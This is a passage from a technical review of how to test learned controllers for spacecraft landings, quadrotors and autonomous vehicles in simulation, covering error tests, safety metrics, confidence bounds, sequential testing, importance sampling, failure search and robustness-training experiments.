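- Missed thrust means that the engine randomly fails to fire for a while. In these runs the spacecraft also holds each command for 15 seconds at Psyche or a minute at 67P, instead of updating it continuously.
- Orbit-determination errors are uniform random errors in the spacecraft's knowledge of its own position and velocity, added at fixed intervals.
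- Execution errors change the thrust by a few per cent in a random direction for a fixed time.

Each test had 200 rollouts and used the same random seeds for both controllers, so neither got easier random draws. The percentages are the shares of rollouts that reached both the target position and the target velocity.

| Error | Size at Psyche | Cloned | Reinforcement-learned | Size at 67P | Cloned | Reinforcement-learned |
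|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | 165 m, 8.5 m/s, 10% of mass | 22% | 100% | 4.5 km, 0.5 m/s, 5% of mass | 100% | 100% |
| Missed thrust | 1 min, chance 1/15 per step | 64.5% | 92.5% | 5 min, chance 1/90 per step | 19% | 96% |
| Orbit determination | 25 m, 1 m/s, every min | 82% | 100% | 5 m, 0.1 m/s, every 5 min | 0% | 74.5% |
| Execution | 5% for 1 min | 0% | 100% | 5% for 5 min | 100% | 100% |

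On Psyche, cloning is ahead of reinforcement learning in the nominal runs but behind in all four tests with errors. However, the nominal runs are compared on fuel and the tests with errors on the share of arrivals, and Holt and colleagues give no fuel figures for the runs with errors. On 67P, reinforcement learning is ahead in the nominal run and ahead or level in every test.

When it starts from the planned position, the clone misses 67P by 102 metres, yet it counts as arriving in all 200 rollouts that start up to kilometres away from that position. The random runs presumably used a looser limit than 5 metres, but Holt and colleagues do not state the limit, so these arrival rates are not directly comparable with the nominal results.

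The comparison also favours reinforcement learning in one respect, because that controller was trained with random starts and random actions. The clone was trained only on optimal paths, and on 67P the orbit-determination errors pushed it far outside them. Some of the gap may therefore come from the training data rather than the method. Testing a clone trained with noise injection or DAgger would help to separate the two effects, and Holt and colleagues suggest adding more paths to the training set.

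On an interplanetary flight from Earth to Mars, the clone succeeded in only 4% of rollouts with initial-condition errors, against 100% for reinforcement learning. However, even in the nominal run the clone arrived at 1,502 metres per second, above the limit of 1,000, so its failures are weak evidence about the effect of those errors. On the other interplanetary task, a transfer to a circular orbit around the Sun, the clone did better than reinforcement learning under missed thrust, with a success rate of 98.5% against 93%.

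### What each measure can hide

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of rollouts that complete the task | Limits broken on the way |
| Safety rate | Share with no violation of a safety limit | A controller that does nothing |
| Joint rate | Share that complete the task with no violation | Whether the failures were crashes or delays |
| Smallest margin | Closest approach to a limit during a rollout | How long the machine stayed that close |
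| Tracking cost | Total squared deviation from the path, often plus control effort | A brief violation, or a crash that ends the count early |
| Gap from the expert | Difference from the expert's result in the same conditions | Faults that the expert shares |
| Time-out rate | Share that reach the time limit without finishing or failing | Whether the machine was stuck or only slow |
| Filter interventions | Share of steps at which the filter changes the action, and the size of the change | Violations that the filter failed to predict |
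| Computing time | Time needed to choose one action | A single late step, if only the average appears |

Consider three invented quadrotor controllers, each with 100 rollouts in the same winds. The third hovers at its starting point until time runs out.

| Controller | Completed, safe | Completed, unsafe | Not completed, safe | Not completed, unsafe | Success rate | Safety rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
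| Plain copy | 80 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| Filtered copy | 83 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 84% | 97% | 83% |
| Hovering | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The hovering controller has the best safety rate, the plain copy has the best success rate, and the filtered copy has the best joint rate. A reader cannot work out the joint rate from the other two, because with 88% success and 84% safety it could be anything from 72% to 84%.

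Safe but unsuccessful runs also occur in published experiments. In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Sportelli, Barr and colleagues (2026) simulated a spacecraft that must come within 5 metres of a target while a guard tries to capture the spacecraft by getting within 10 metres of it. The controller was an MPC program that adjusts its own settings, not a learned copy. Of 1,000 runs, 940 succeeded, 44 timed out and 16 ended in capture. The success rate was therefore 94%, and the safety rate was 98.4% if capture is the only violation. Some runs timed out because the controller kept the spacecraft away from the guard instead of closing in on the target.

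Sportelli and colleagues also logged how active the safety constraints were. When their controller finds no plan that satisfies every constraint, it cuts the weight on avoiding the guard to half, then to 30%, and as a last resort to zero. A run can therefore end safely even though the controller ignored the guard for part of it, which researchers could detect only from the log.

Safety often means meeting several limits at once. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) count a landing as safe only if it meets six: position, vertical speed, horizontal speed, pitch and firm contact of each of two legs. A controller that meets each limit in 98% of rollouts could meet all six in anywhere from 88% to 98%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Multiplying the six rates would assume that the failures are independent,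 but a vehicle that comes in too fast is also likely to land in the wrong place. Jiang and Yang trained their controllers by reinforcement learning, and some rollouts with high reward still ended in unsafe landings.

Margins can show a weakness that the success rate does not show. Both controllers succeeded in the nominal Psyche landing, but the clone's velocity error was 9% below the limit, compared with 16% for the reinforcement-learned controller.

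### Settings that a report must state

In a separate comparison of 25 runs, Sportelli and colleagues' adaptive controller succeeded in 72% of them, well below the 94% in the set of 1,000. A controller with a true success rate of 94% would do that badly in only about one set of 25 in 2,000, so the conditions probably differed, but Sportelli and colleagues do not explain how. To let others reproduce a result, a report needs to state:

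- the simulator and its version, the physics time step, the control rate and how long the machine holds each command;
- the exact version of each controller, how the developers selected it and how many times they repeated the training;
- the conditions and states covered in training, next to those covered in the test;
- the distribution, limits and units of every perturbation, and whether it stays fixed during a rollout or changes, and how often;
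- which perturbations act together, and any correlation between them;
- whether the conditions come from random draws, a grid or a search, with the random seeds and whether every controller faced the same conditions;
- the number of rollouts, with an interval around each rate;
- the definition of success and every safety limit and tolerance, for the nominal and the uncertain runs;
- the time limit, and how the scoring treats time-outs, simulator errors and steps at which a filter finds no permitted action;
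- the filter's model and margins, and any rule that lets it relax a constraint;
- the processor used to measure computing time, and the longest time as well as the average.

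## How many simulated runs a claim needs

A controller that is safe in 188 of 200 rollouts has a measured safety rate of 94%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 97%. A developer who needs a rate of at least 95% can't tell from this test whether the controller is good enough.

### Exact intervals

If the rollouts are independent and all have the same failure probability q, the number of failures k in n rollouts follows the binomial distribution:

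P(k failures) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] q^k (1 − q)^(n − k).

The tester chooses an error rate, usually 5%, and takes as the upper bound the largest q at which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least that rate. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) prove in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that, with a 5% error rate, this bound is at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of tests, for any number of rollouts and any machine. Many common approximations lack that guarantee. For example, the textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of zero width after ten successes in ten runs.

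If none of the n runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound q on the failure probability solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n.

| Runs | Upper bound on failure rate, no failures | Upper bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

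At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten runs support a success rate of at least 74%, and 200 in 200 support at least 98.5%. After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one run fails. These bounds apply only to the simulator and its distribution of test conditions, and no number of simulated runs removes the sim-to-real gap.

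The bound also assumes that the tester didn't use the same rollouts to choose the controller. Suppose a team trains 20 controllers, each safe in 85% of rollouts, and tests each one 20 times. The chance that at least one is safe in all 20 rollouts is 55%, and its exact lower bound would be 86%, above its true rate. Vincent and colleagues show that picking the best of several candidates requires a correction. The simplest one divides the 5% error rate by the number of candidates, which lowers the bound for 20 safe rollouts from 86% to 74%. The team can also retest the chosen controller on new rollouts.

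### Telling two controllers apart

Suppose a plain copy of the expert succeeds in 60% of rollouts and a robust copy in 70%. A test of the difference has a significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and a power, which is the chance of finding a difference that is really there. With p₁ and p₂ for the two success rates and p̄ for their average, a 5% significance level and 80% power require about

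n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs per controller. For 60% and 70%, that is 356 each. Telling 60% from 90% takes only 32, while telling 60% from 65% takes 1,471, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs.

Robot researchers usually work with far fewer runs. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) put the number at 10 to 60 hardware trials per setting. With 50 runs per controller, the chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% is about 18%.

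A simulator offers a cheap improvement, which is to run both controllers on the same random draws, as Holt and colleagues did in their landing tests. Some draws are easy and both controllers succeed. Others are hopeless and both fail. Only the discordant pairs, in which one succeeds and the other fails, carry information about which controller is better. Here is an invented example with 100 shared draws:

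| | Robust copy succeeds | Robust copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain copy succeeds** | 57 | 3 |
| **Plain copy fails** | 13 | 27 |

The success rates are again 60% and 70%. McNemar's test discards the 84 draws on which the controllers agreed and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the other 16 at least as unevenly as 13 to 3. That probability is 2.1%, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. Treating the same results as two unrelated sets of 100 runs would have given a p-value of about 14%.

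If one controller succeeds and the other fails on 16% of draws, a paired test needs about 124 shared draws for 80% power, while an unpaired test needs 356 runs per controller. The reduction depends on how strongly the draws determine the outcome. If the two controllers' results were independent, they would differ on 46% of draws and the paired test would need 359, so pairing wouldn't reduce the number of runs needed. A report should give all four counts (both succeed, both fail, only the first succeeds, only the second succeeds), because the two success rates alone don't determine them.

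If the simulator draws each gust from a single stream of random numbers during the run, two controllers tested with the same seed can face different winds once one of them triggers an extra draw. Generating the whole wind sequence before the run avoids this.

### Variation between training runs

So far the network has been fixed. If the developers train again with different random starting weights, a different order of training examples or a new set of demonstrations, they get a different network with a different success rate. More rollouts of the first network give a more precise estimate of its success rate, but they don't show how much the next network's rate will differ.

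Let m be the number of independently trained networks and n the number of rollouts for each. The variance of the average success rate is

τ²/m + v/(mn),

where τ is the standard deviation of the networks' true success rates and v is the average of p(1 − p) over the networks. Increasing n shrinks only the second term.

Suppose five networks trained with the same recipe succeed in 94%, 91%, 78%, 96% and 86% of 200 rollouts each. Their average is 89%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points. Rollout noise alone would produce only about 2.2 points, so most of the spread comes from training. Pooling the 1,000 rollouts as though they came from one network gives a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 91%, but a t-interval that treats the five networks as the sample runs from about 80% to 98%. Running ten times as many rollouts per network would barely narrow this second interval.

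The right interval depends on the claim. A developer who will deploy one network needs the exact interval for that network. A claim that robustness training helps is about a training method, so testing it requires several networks trained with the method and several without, each counted as one observation. A report can list each network's rate with its own interval, then the average rate with an interval that reflects the number of networks.

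### Looking at the results early

Checking the results after every batch of runs and stopping once the difference is significant raises the chance of a false finding. If two controllers are equally good and the tester applies an ordinary 5% test at each check, that chance is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 25% with 20. Each check is another opportunity to stop on a lucky streak, before collecting the later runs that would have cancelled it out. Ordinary 95% intervals have the same problem if the tester stops when one of them first excludes zero difference.

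Snyder and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulation. They applied Barnard's test, a standard comparison of two success rates, after each trial, and its false-positive rate went above the 5% limit. Their own method, STEP, allows a look after every trial because it accounts for all of them in advance:

1. The tester fixes the permitted rate of false findings, say 5%, and the largest number of trials per controller, say 500.
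2. The tester spreads the 5% evenly over the 500 trials, so each trial may add 0.01 percentage points of risk.
3. For every possible score after n trials, such as 12 successes against 19 after 25, a computer calculates how likely two equally good controllers would be to reach that score without an earlier stop. It repeats the calculation for a range of shared success rates, since nobody knows the true one.
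4. An optimisation marks as many scores as possible as stopping points, while keeping the accumulated risk within the budget for every shared success rate.
5. The tester runs each controller once, updates the score and looks it up. The score means that the new controller is better, that it is worse, or that the tester should run another trial. If trial 500 brings no decision, the test ends undecided.

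STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests, and it can save far more compared with running a fixed number of trials. In one comparison on a real two-armed robot, two controllers succeeded at folding a towel in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP would have stopped after 19. The controllers were checkpoints from one training run and their validation errors differed by only 16%, so validation loss can be a poor guide to performance in rollouts.

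Close comparisons still need many trials. Snyder and colleagues tested a controller that places a carrot on a plate, in scenes that contained distracting objects either 20% or 40% of the time. It succeeded in 68 of 100 trials in the 20% setting and 59 of 100 in the 40% setting. Neither STEP nor the other sequential tests reached a decision. If those were the true success rates, a confident decision would require allowing up to about 500 trials per setting.

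STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks that a robot completes. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value X = 1. After each pair of trials, with scores r₀ for the baseline and r₁ for the new controller, the tester multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

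where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on earlier trials but not on the current one. The tester stops and declares the new controller better when X reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error rate. With ξ = 0.5 and scores of 0.8 against 0.4, for example, the factor is 1.2, and 17 such pairs in a row would be enough.

X works like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt. If the new controller is no better, the factor averages at most 1, so the gambler doesn't gain money on average. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks. This bound depends only on the average difference within a pair, so it still holds if both controllers face the same random draw. With success-or-failure scores, X changes only on discordant pairs, in which one controller succeeds and the other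 fails. STEP calculates its risks as if the two outcomes were independent, so it doesn't exploit shared draws.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues reanalysed five simulated robot tasks on which a fixed design would have used 2,000 rollouts in total. STEP needed 1,280 rollouts with success-or-failure scores, and N-SCORE needed 598 with graded scores. An older general-purpose test did about as well on the graded scores, needing 604, so most of the saving came from the finer scores rather than from N-SCORE. However, showing that a controller completes a larger share of subtasks on average does not show that it has a higher success rate. On a real robot that cut an apple, N-SCORE found a difference in graded scores after 29 trials per controller, but no test found a difference in success rates with 50 trials.

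### Approving a single controller

Sometimes the question is whether one controller meets a fixed requirement. Jiang and Yang treat this as a Bayesian decision. They start with a prior distribution for the safety rate p, written Beta(α₀, β₀), and update it as the rollouts come in. After S safe and F unsafe rollouts, the posterior distribution is

p | data ~ Beta(α₀ + S, β₀ + F).

From this they calculate the probability that p is at least 0.95. They approve the controller if that probability reaches 95%, reject it if the probability falls to 5%, and otherwise run another rollout. They make no decision before rollout 30 and stop at 100. Their prior is Beta(1, 1), under which every safety rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With these settings, four failures in the first 30 rollouts lead to rejection.

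Jiang and Yang applied the rule to 12 saved versions of reinforcement-learned landing controllers. It rejected nine, all within 32 rollouts, and approved one. The other two were still undecided after 100 rollouts. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time. A rule that only compared the observed rate with 95% would have approved it, but the posterior probability that the controller met the requirement was 57%. The approved controller had a success rate of 99% and a posterior probability of 96%.

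However, Jiang and Yang report that the approved controller's test stopped at rollout 74, which doesn't fit the rule. Under their settings, approval takes 58 rollouts with no failures, 92 with one, and more than 100 with two. Within the first 100 rollouts, the rule can therefore approve a controller only at rollout 58 or 92.

The number of clean rollouts needed also depends heavily on the prior. Adding one imagined failure to the uniform prior raises the number from 58 to 91, while adding 18 imagined successes instead lowers it to 40. Jiang and Yang used only the uniform prior, so their results don't show how many of the 12 decisions depend on that choice.

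Given the prior, the posterior probability means the same thing however often the tester checks the results, but the long-run rate of false approvals does change with the number of checks. A controller whose true safety rate is just under 95% has two chances to pass, so the rule approves it in about 8% of tests. The rule approves a controller that is 96% safe, and so meets the requirement, in only about 15% of tests. One hundred rollouts are too few to tell these two controllers apart. Jiang and Yang leave measuring false-approval rates to future work.

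### Weighting the rare failures

Plain random rollouts become impractical for very safe controllers. Measuring a failure probability of about 10^−r with a 10% relative error takes about 10^(r+2) runs, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). This is because the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so the tester has to see about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million runs.

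Detailed simulators are also slow. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, and 2,000 runs took just over 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take 16 days and a million would take a year and a half, unless the work were spread over many machines.

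Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let D(c) be the probability of condition c under the test distribution and G(c) its probability under the distribution that the tester actually draws from. The failure probability is the sum of D(c) over the conditions that cause failure. Multiplying and dividing by G(c) leaves it unchanged:

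q = Σ D(c) = Σ [D(c)/G(c)] G(c), summed over the failing conditions.

The right-hand side is an average under G in which a failed run under condition c counts as w(c) = D(c)/G(c) and a safe run counts as zero. To estimate it, the tester draws n conditions from G, adds up the weights of the runs that fail and divides by n.

Suppose strong wind occurs in 1 of 1,000 flights, and a quadrotor crashes in half of the flights with strong wind and in no others. The true failure rate is 0.0005. A plain test of 1,000 flights would have a 61% chance of containing no crash at all. Instead, the tester simulates strong wind in half of the flights:

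| Wind | Probability under D | Probability under G | Weight | Runs | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Other | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, with a standard error of about 5% of that value. Plain sampling would need around 670,000 runs to be as precise. The unweighted share of crashes, 25%, is 500 times too high.

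The method depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose the quadrotor also crashes in 1 of 1,000 flights without strong wind, so that the true failure rate is about 0.0015. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 flights without strong wind crashes, in which case the estimate would be about 0.0005, a third of the true value, with a misleadingly small standard error. The estimate is unbiased if G gives some probability to every failure possible under D, a minimum requirement stated in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024).

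Long rollouts are harder still because, if the simulator draws a new disturbance at every step, a rollout's weight is the product of the ratios at all the steps. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step multiplies to about 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 to about 0.00003, so a few rollouts can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues train a network to choose the disturbance distribution from the current state. In a test where a controller must keep a pendulum upright, the network learned to push the pendulum further the way it was already leaning.

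Because the runs have unequal weights, the exact binomial bound no longer applies. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They draw a fixed share of the conditions from D itself, which caps the weights at a known maximum W, and prove that with probability at least 1 − β

q ≤ q̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

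where q̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. When the tester samples the failure region well, V is small and the bound closes in on the true rate in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. Dietrich and colleagues saw this on a simulated cruise-control system, where their bound converged faster than the binomial one.

The weighted bound is loose when there are few runs. In the wind example, W is 1.998, and with β = 5% the bound after 1,000 runs is 1.8%, or 36 times the estimate. With 1,000 plain runs and no failures, the bound would be 0.3%. Nearly all of the 1.8% comes from the last term, which allows for heavily weighted failures that haven't occurred yet, such as the crashes without strong wind. The weighted bound becomes tighter than the plain one only after about 200,000 runs.

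### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing gives up on the rate and looks for the most probable way to make the system fail. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe it as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner controls the disturbances instead of the vehicle. Warner and colleagues used it on the truck. Another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane, and at each step the learner adds an error a to the position at which the truck perceives that vehicle. The learner's reward is

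- log p(a) at each step, where p(a) is the probability density of that error;
- 0 at the end of a run with a collision;
- −α − c·d at the end of a run without one, where d is the smallest distance between the vehicles and α and c are constants that the tester sets.

The sum of the logarithms over a run is the log-probability of the whole error sequence, so among the sequences that cause a collision, the most probable one earns the highest reward. The last term guides the learner towards near misses before it has found any collision.

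Warner and colleagues tried a second search method, DiFS, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the error sequences that bring the vehicles closest together. Both methods used the same truck software and model of sensor error as the random runs.

| Method | Runs | Share with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% |

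Only the first row estimates how often the truck would collide under the assumed sensor errors, with an exact upper bound of 0.15%. The other two percentages measure how good the search is at causing collisions. While tuning adaptive stress testing, Warner and colleagues got collision shares from 3% to 100% by changing the search settings, without changing the truck's software. Lipkis and Agogino warn that probabilities from accelerated sampling in general may mislead.

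A single collision found by search disproves the claim that the truck avoids every collision when its sensors meet the specification, and engineers can replay it to find the cause. Of the nine collisions that DiFS found, four were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes and five were failures of the planning software. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away, the trained stress tester still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance, so the weakness extended beyond the original scenario.

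A search can also miss failures, including more probable ones than those it finds. The collisions found by adaptive stress testing all followed a similar pattern, and their error sequences were far less probable than those from DiFS. The reward favours probable sequences, but a large penalty α for runs without a collision trains the learner to cause one even when that takes very improbable errors.

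Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most probable failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. The total probability of failure can still be much higher. If the most probable failing sequence has a probability of one in a billion, but a million failing sequences are about equally probable, the system fails about once in 1,000 runs.

Testers can use runs from a search for failures to estimate the failure probability if they know how likely the search was to choose each condition and can weight the runs accordingly. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss and Kochenderfer (2023) fit a statistical model to the runs so far, use it to search for failures and find the most probable one, and then estimate the failure probability by importance sampling. They reported that the method was already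 supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

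## Simulation experiments with and without robustness training

How much robustness training helps an imitation-learned controller varies across simulation studies. In some it makes no visible difference, while in others the controller always fails without it and almost never fails with it. Much of this variation comes from the choice of perturbation, which can reverse the conclusion even within one study.

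### A quadrotor in wind and with altered drag

In 2023, Tagliabue and How trained networks to fly a simulated quadrotor around a figure of eight for 7 seconds, or 70 control steps. The expert was always robust tube MPC, with a tube wide enough for any disturbing force up to 35% of the drone's weight. Only the training data differed, with plain cloning and DAgger using flights in still air and domain randomization adding random forces.

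Tube-guided augmentation also used flights in still air, but added states at the corners or face centres of the box around the tube. Tagliabue and How labelled these states with the tube's correction rule instead of solving a new optimisation. To find the box, they simulated many disturbed runs and measured how far the state strayed. As a check, they tried sampling from only 5% of the tube's cross-section, and interpolating between recorded pairs.

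After each new demonstration, they retrained the network and flew it ten times from slightly different starts. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. In the wind test, a force of 25% to 30% of the drone's weight pushed it in a random direction. In the drag test, the simulator's drag coefficients differed from those in training. A flight counted as a success if it never broke a limit on the state, so the success rate measures safety. The cost gap is the relative difference between the network's tracking cost and the expert's.

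| Extra data | Imitation method | Success in wind | Cost gap in wind | Success with altered drag | Cost gap with altered drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cloning | 0% | 22.8% | 100% | 37.2% |
| None | DAgger | 97.6% | 13.6% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Interpolation | Cloning | 0% | 23.3% | 99.9% | 36.7% |
| Interpolation | DAgger | 92.9% | 26.9% | 100% | 3.7% |
| 5% of the tube | Cloning | 53.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 2.7% |
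| 5% of the tube | DAgger | 83.3% | 22.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Domain randomization | Cloning | 98.7% | 6.8% | 100% | 8.5% |
| Domain randomization | DAgger | 99.1% | 6.7% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Tube, corners | Either | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Tube, face centres | Cloning | 99.9% | 6.2% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Tube, face centres | DAgger | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 2.8% |

In wind, the plain copy broke a limit in every flight. Success rates in still air and with altered drag did not reveal the need for robustness training, because every method reached 100% in both conditions. The cost gap with altered drag was some indication of it, since the plain copy's cost differed from the expert's by 37% and the tube-guided copy's by only 2.8%.

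The width of the sampled region also affected the success rate. With cloning, the 5% version succeeded in only about half of the windy flights, even though it used the same labelling rule and as many extra states as the face-centre version.

The wind test suited the robust methods, because domain randomization trained on exactly the range of forces used in the test and the tube allowed for forces beyond that range. The results therefore show that both methods work within the range they were designed for, but not how they perform in stronger wind. Zhao, Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation*, report that tube-guided copies make large errors under large disturbances because they cannot adapt. They add a second network that estimates the current conditions from recent states and actions and passes the estimate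 to the controller. In simulation, the adaptive version kept its average position error to 6.1 centimetres in wind that pushed with a force of about half the drone's weight, 36% stronger than any it had trained in.

### More robust, or only quicker to train?

Tube-guided augmentation made the controller far more robust than plain cloning did. Its main advantage over domain randomization was that it needed fewer demonstrations. The success rates of these two methods in wind differed by about one percentage point. Each rate comes from roughly 1,100 flights, but the flights come from only ten training seeds, so one or two poor networks could account for the difference.

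The reduction in demonstrations is much larger. In wind, domain randomization first averaged 100% after 15 demonstrations with cloning and 20 with DAgger, while the tube-guided copies did so after one. This matters less when demonstrations are easy to collect. Tagliabue and How report training times of 10.8 seconds for DAgger with domain randomization and 3.8 seconds for DAgger with the 16 face centres. The 256 corners took 114 seconds, so that version was slower to train than domain randomization despite needing fewer demonstrations.

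Demonstrations are harder to collect on a real machine, where the developer may have no way to produce random wind. Tagliabue and How trained one network from a single real flight around a circle in a laboratory without disturbances. The network then flew the circle with a drag board or a hanging load, neither of which was in its training data.

Tagliabue and How found a larger saving on a harder task, a full flip. The expert for this task uses a nonlinear model, and the simple correction rule no longer applies. Labelling each extra state exactly would take a new optimisation, so they calculate once per time step how the expert's action changes with small changes in the state. This calculation takes about a third as long as the optimisation. They then use the resulting matrix to label all the extra states at that step, although these labels are approximate.

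DAgger with domain randomization succeeded in 82% of flips in wind after 50 demonstrations, 97% after 100, and 99% after 200, which took 33 minutes of training. Cloning with 25 random states from the tube at each step succeeded in all 200 test flips after one demonstration and 87 seconds of training.

Later work kept the method but added demonstrations to improve precision. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) describes training on augmented data, then discarding it and fine-tuning on typically ten more demonstrations. The developers save the network after each demonstration and choose among the saved versions by testing them under disturbances in a detailed simulator. Measuring the chosen network's success rate would then require new rollouts that weren't used to choose it.

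### The same quadrotor on real flights

Tagliabue and How also flew a real quadrotor in 27-second trials with a 250-gram hanging load, a surface that added drag, and wind of up to 10 metres per second. The table gives average errors in centimetres, horizontal then vertical. The two experts' errors are distances from the desired path, while the two copies' errors are distances from the robust expert's flight under the same type of disturbance.

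| Flight | Ordinary MPC | Robust tube MPC | DAgger with randomization | Tube-guided copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, undisturbed | 14.3 / 14.5 | 14.4 / 11.4 | 6.2 / 12.4 | 5.7 / 12.1 |
| Figure of eight, load | 15.8 / 41.8 | 15.8 / 42.3 | 9.1 / 6.0 | 8.1 / 10.0 |
| Circle, undisturbed | 15.1 / 18.3 | 27.0 / 16.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 3.4 |
| Circle, load | 20.7 / 56.3 | 30.9 / 56.1 | 5.9 / 10.3 | 6.7 / 9.0 |
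| Circle, load and wind | 19.3 / 50.6 | 29.1 / 43.3 | 4.3 / 3.3 | 3.6 / 4.0 |
| Circle, drag and wind | 21.9 / 28.4 | 33.8 / 28.7 | 5.2 / 2.5 | 6.0 / 3.3 |

The tube-guided copy needed one simulated demonstration, while the randomized copy needed 10 for the figure of eight and 20 for the circle. Their errors are similar, and the small differences mean little because each average covers only two or three flights. The comparison supports the claim that tube guidance requires fewer demonstrations, but it cannot show how much robustness training added on the real machine because no plain copy flew.

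The experts' columns show that robustness reduced accuracy on the circle. The circle ran close to the limits on the drone's position, and the robust expert kept its distance from them, which raised its horizontal error from 15 to 27 centimetres even without disturbances. On the figure of eight, which had no tight limits, there was almost no difference. The robust expert and both copies stayed within the limits throughout, while the ordinary MPC broke one when the drone carried the load in wind.

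### Pushing the expert towards danger

Random disturbances seldom bring a careful expert close to an accident, so its demonstrations contain few last-moment recoveries. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, choose the disturbance deliberately:

1. Before collecting data, they compute a value V(x) for every state x. It is the closest the machine will come to an obstacle from there if it steers as well as possible while the disturbance does its worst. A value at or below zero means that the machine can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision.
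2. At each step of a demonstration, they draw a strength at random between zero and a chosen bound.
3. They add a push of that strength to the expert's command, in the direction that lowers V fastest.
4. They record the state with the expert's own command, without the push.

A robot passing an obstacle on its left is pushed left, and the recordings show the expert steering right. Because the strength of the push is random, some demonstrations stay close to normal.

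Computing V on a grid took 17 seconds for a robot with three state variables and about a million grid points. With six variables, the same resolution would need about a trillion points. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, avoid the grid with MPC-SafeGIL. At each state they simulate several hundred random command sequences, average the ones that keep the robot furthest from the obstacles, and push the robot in the direction opposite to the resulting command.

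On the three-variable robot, the two methods' disturbances had a mean squared difference of 0.19. Each disturbance was either +0.5 or −0.5 radians per second, so the two must have had opposite signs in about 19% of the sampled states. The approximation is fairly rough, but it works with any simulator, including one for a four-legged robot whose equations are unavailable.

Both groups varied the bound, which the table gives as a share of the largest command. The failure rate is the share of rollouts with a collision or, for the taxiing aircraft, a departure from the runway. The cost covers only the safe rollouts, and its units differ between the two tasks.

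| Task | Bound | Failure rate | Cost of safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot among obstacles | 0.2 | 19% | 2,975 |
| | 0.4 | 11% | 3,089 |
| | 0.6 | 7% | 3,156 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 0.1 | 66% | 9.5 |
| | 0.3 | 63% | 12.6 |
| | 0.5 | 11% | 14.1 |
| Four-legged robot among obstacles | 0.3 | 37% | not given |
| | 0.5 | 34% | not given |
| | 0.7 | 19% | not given |

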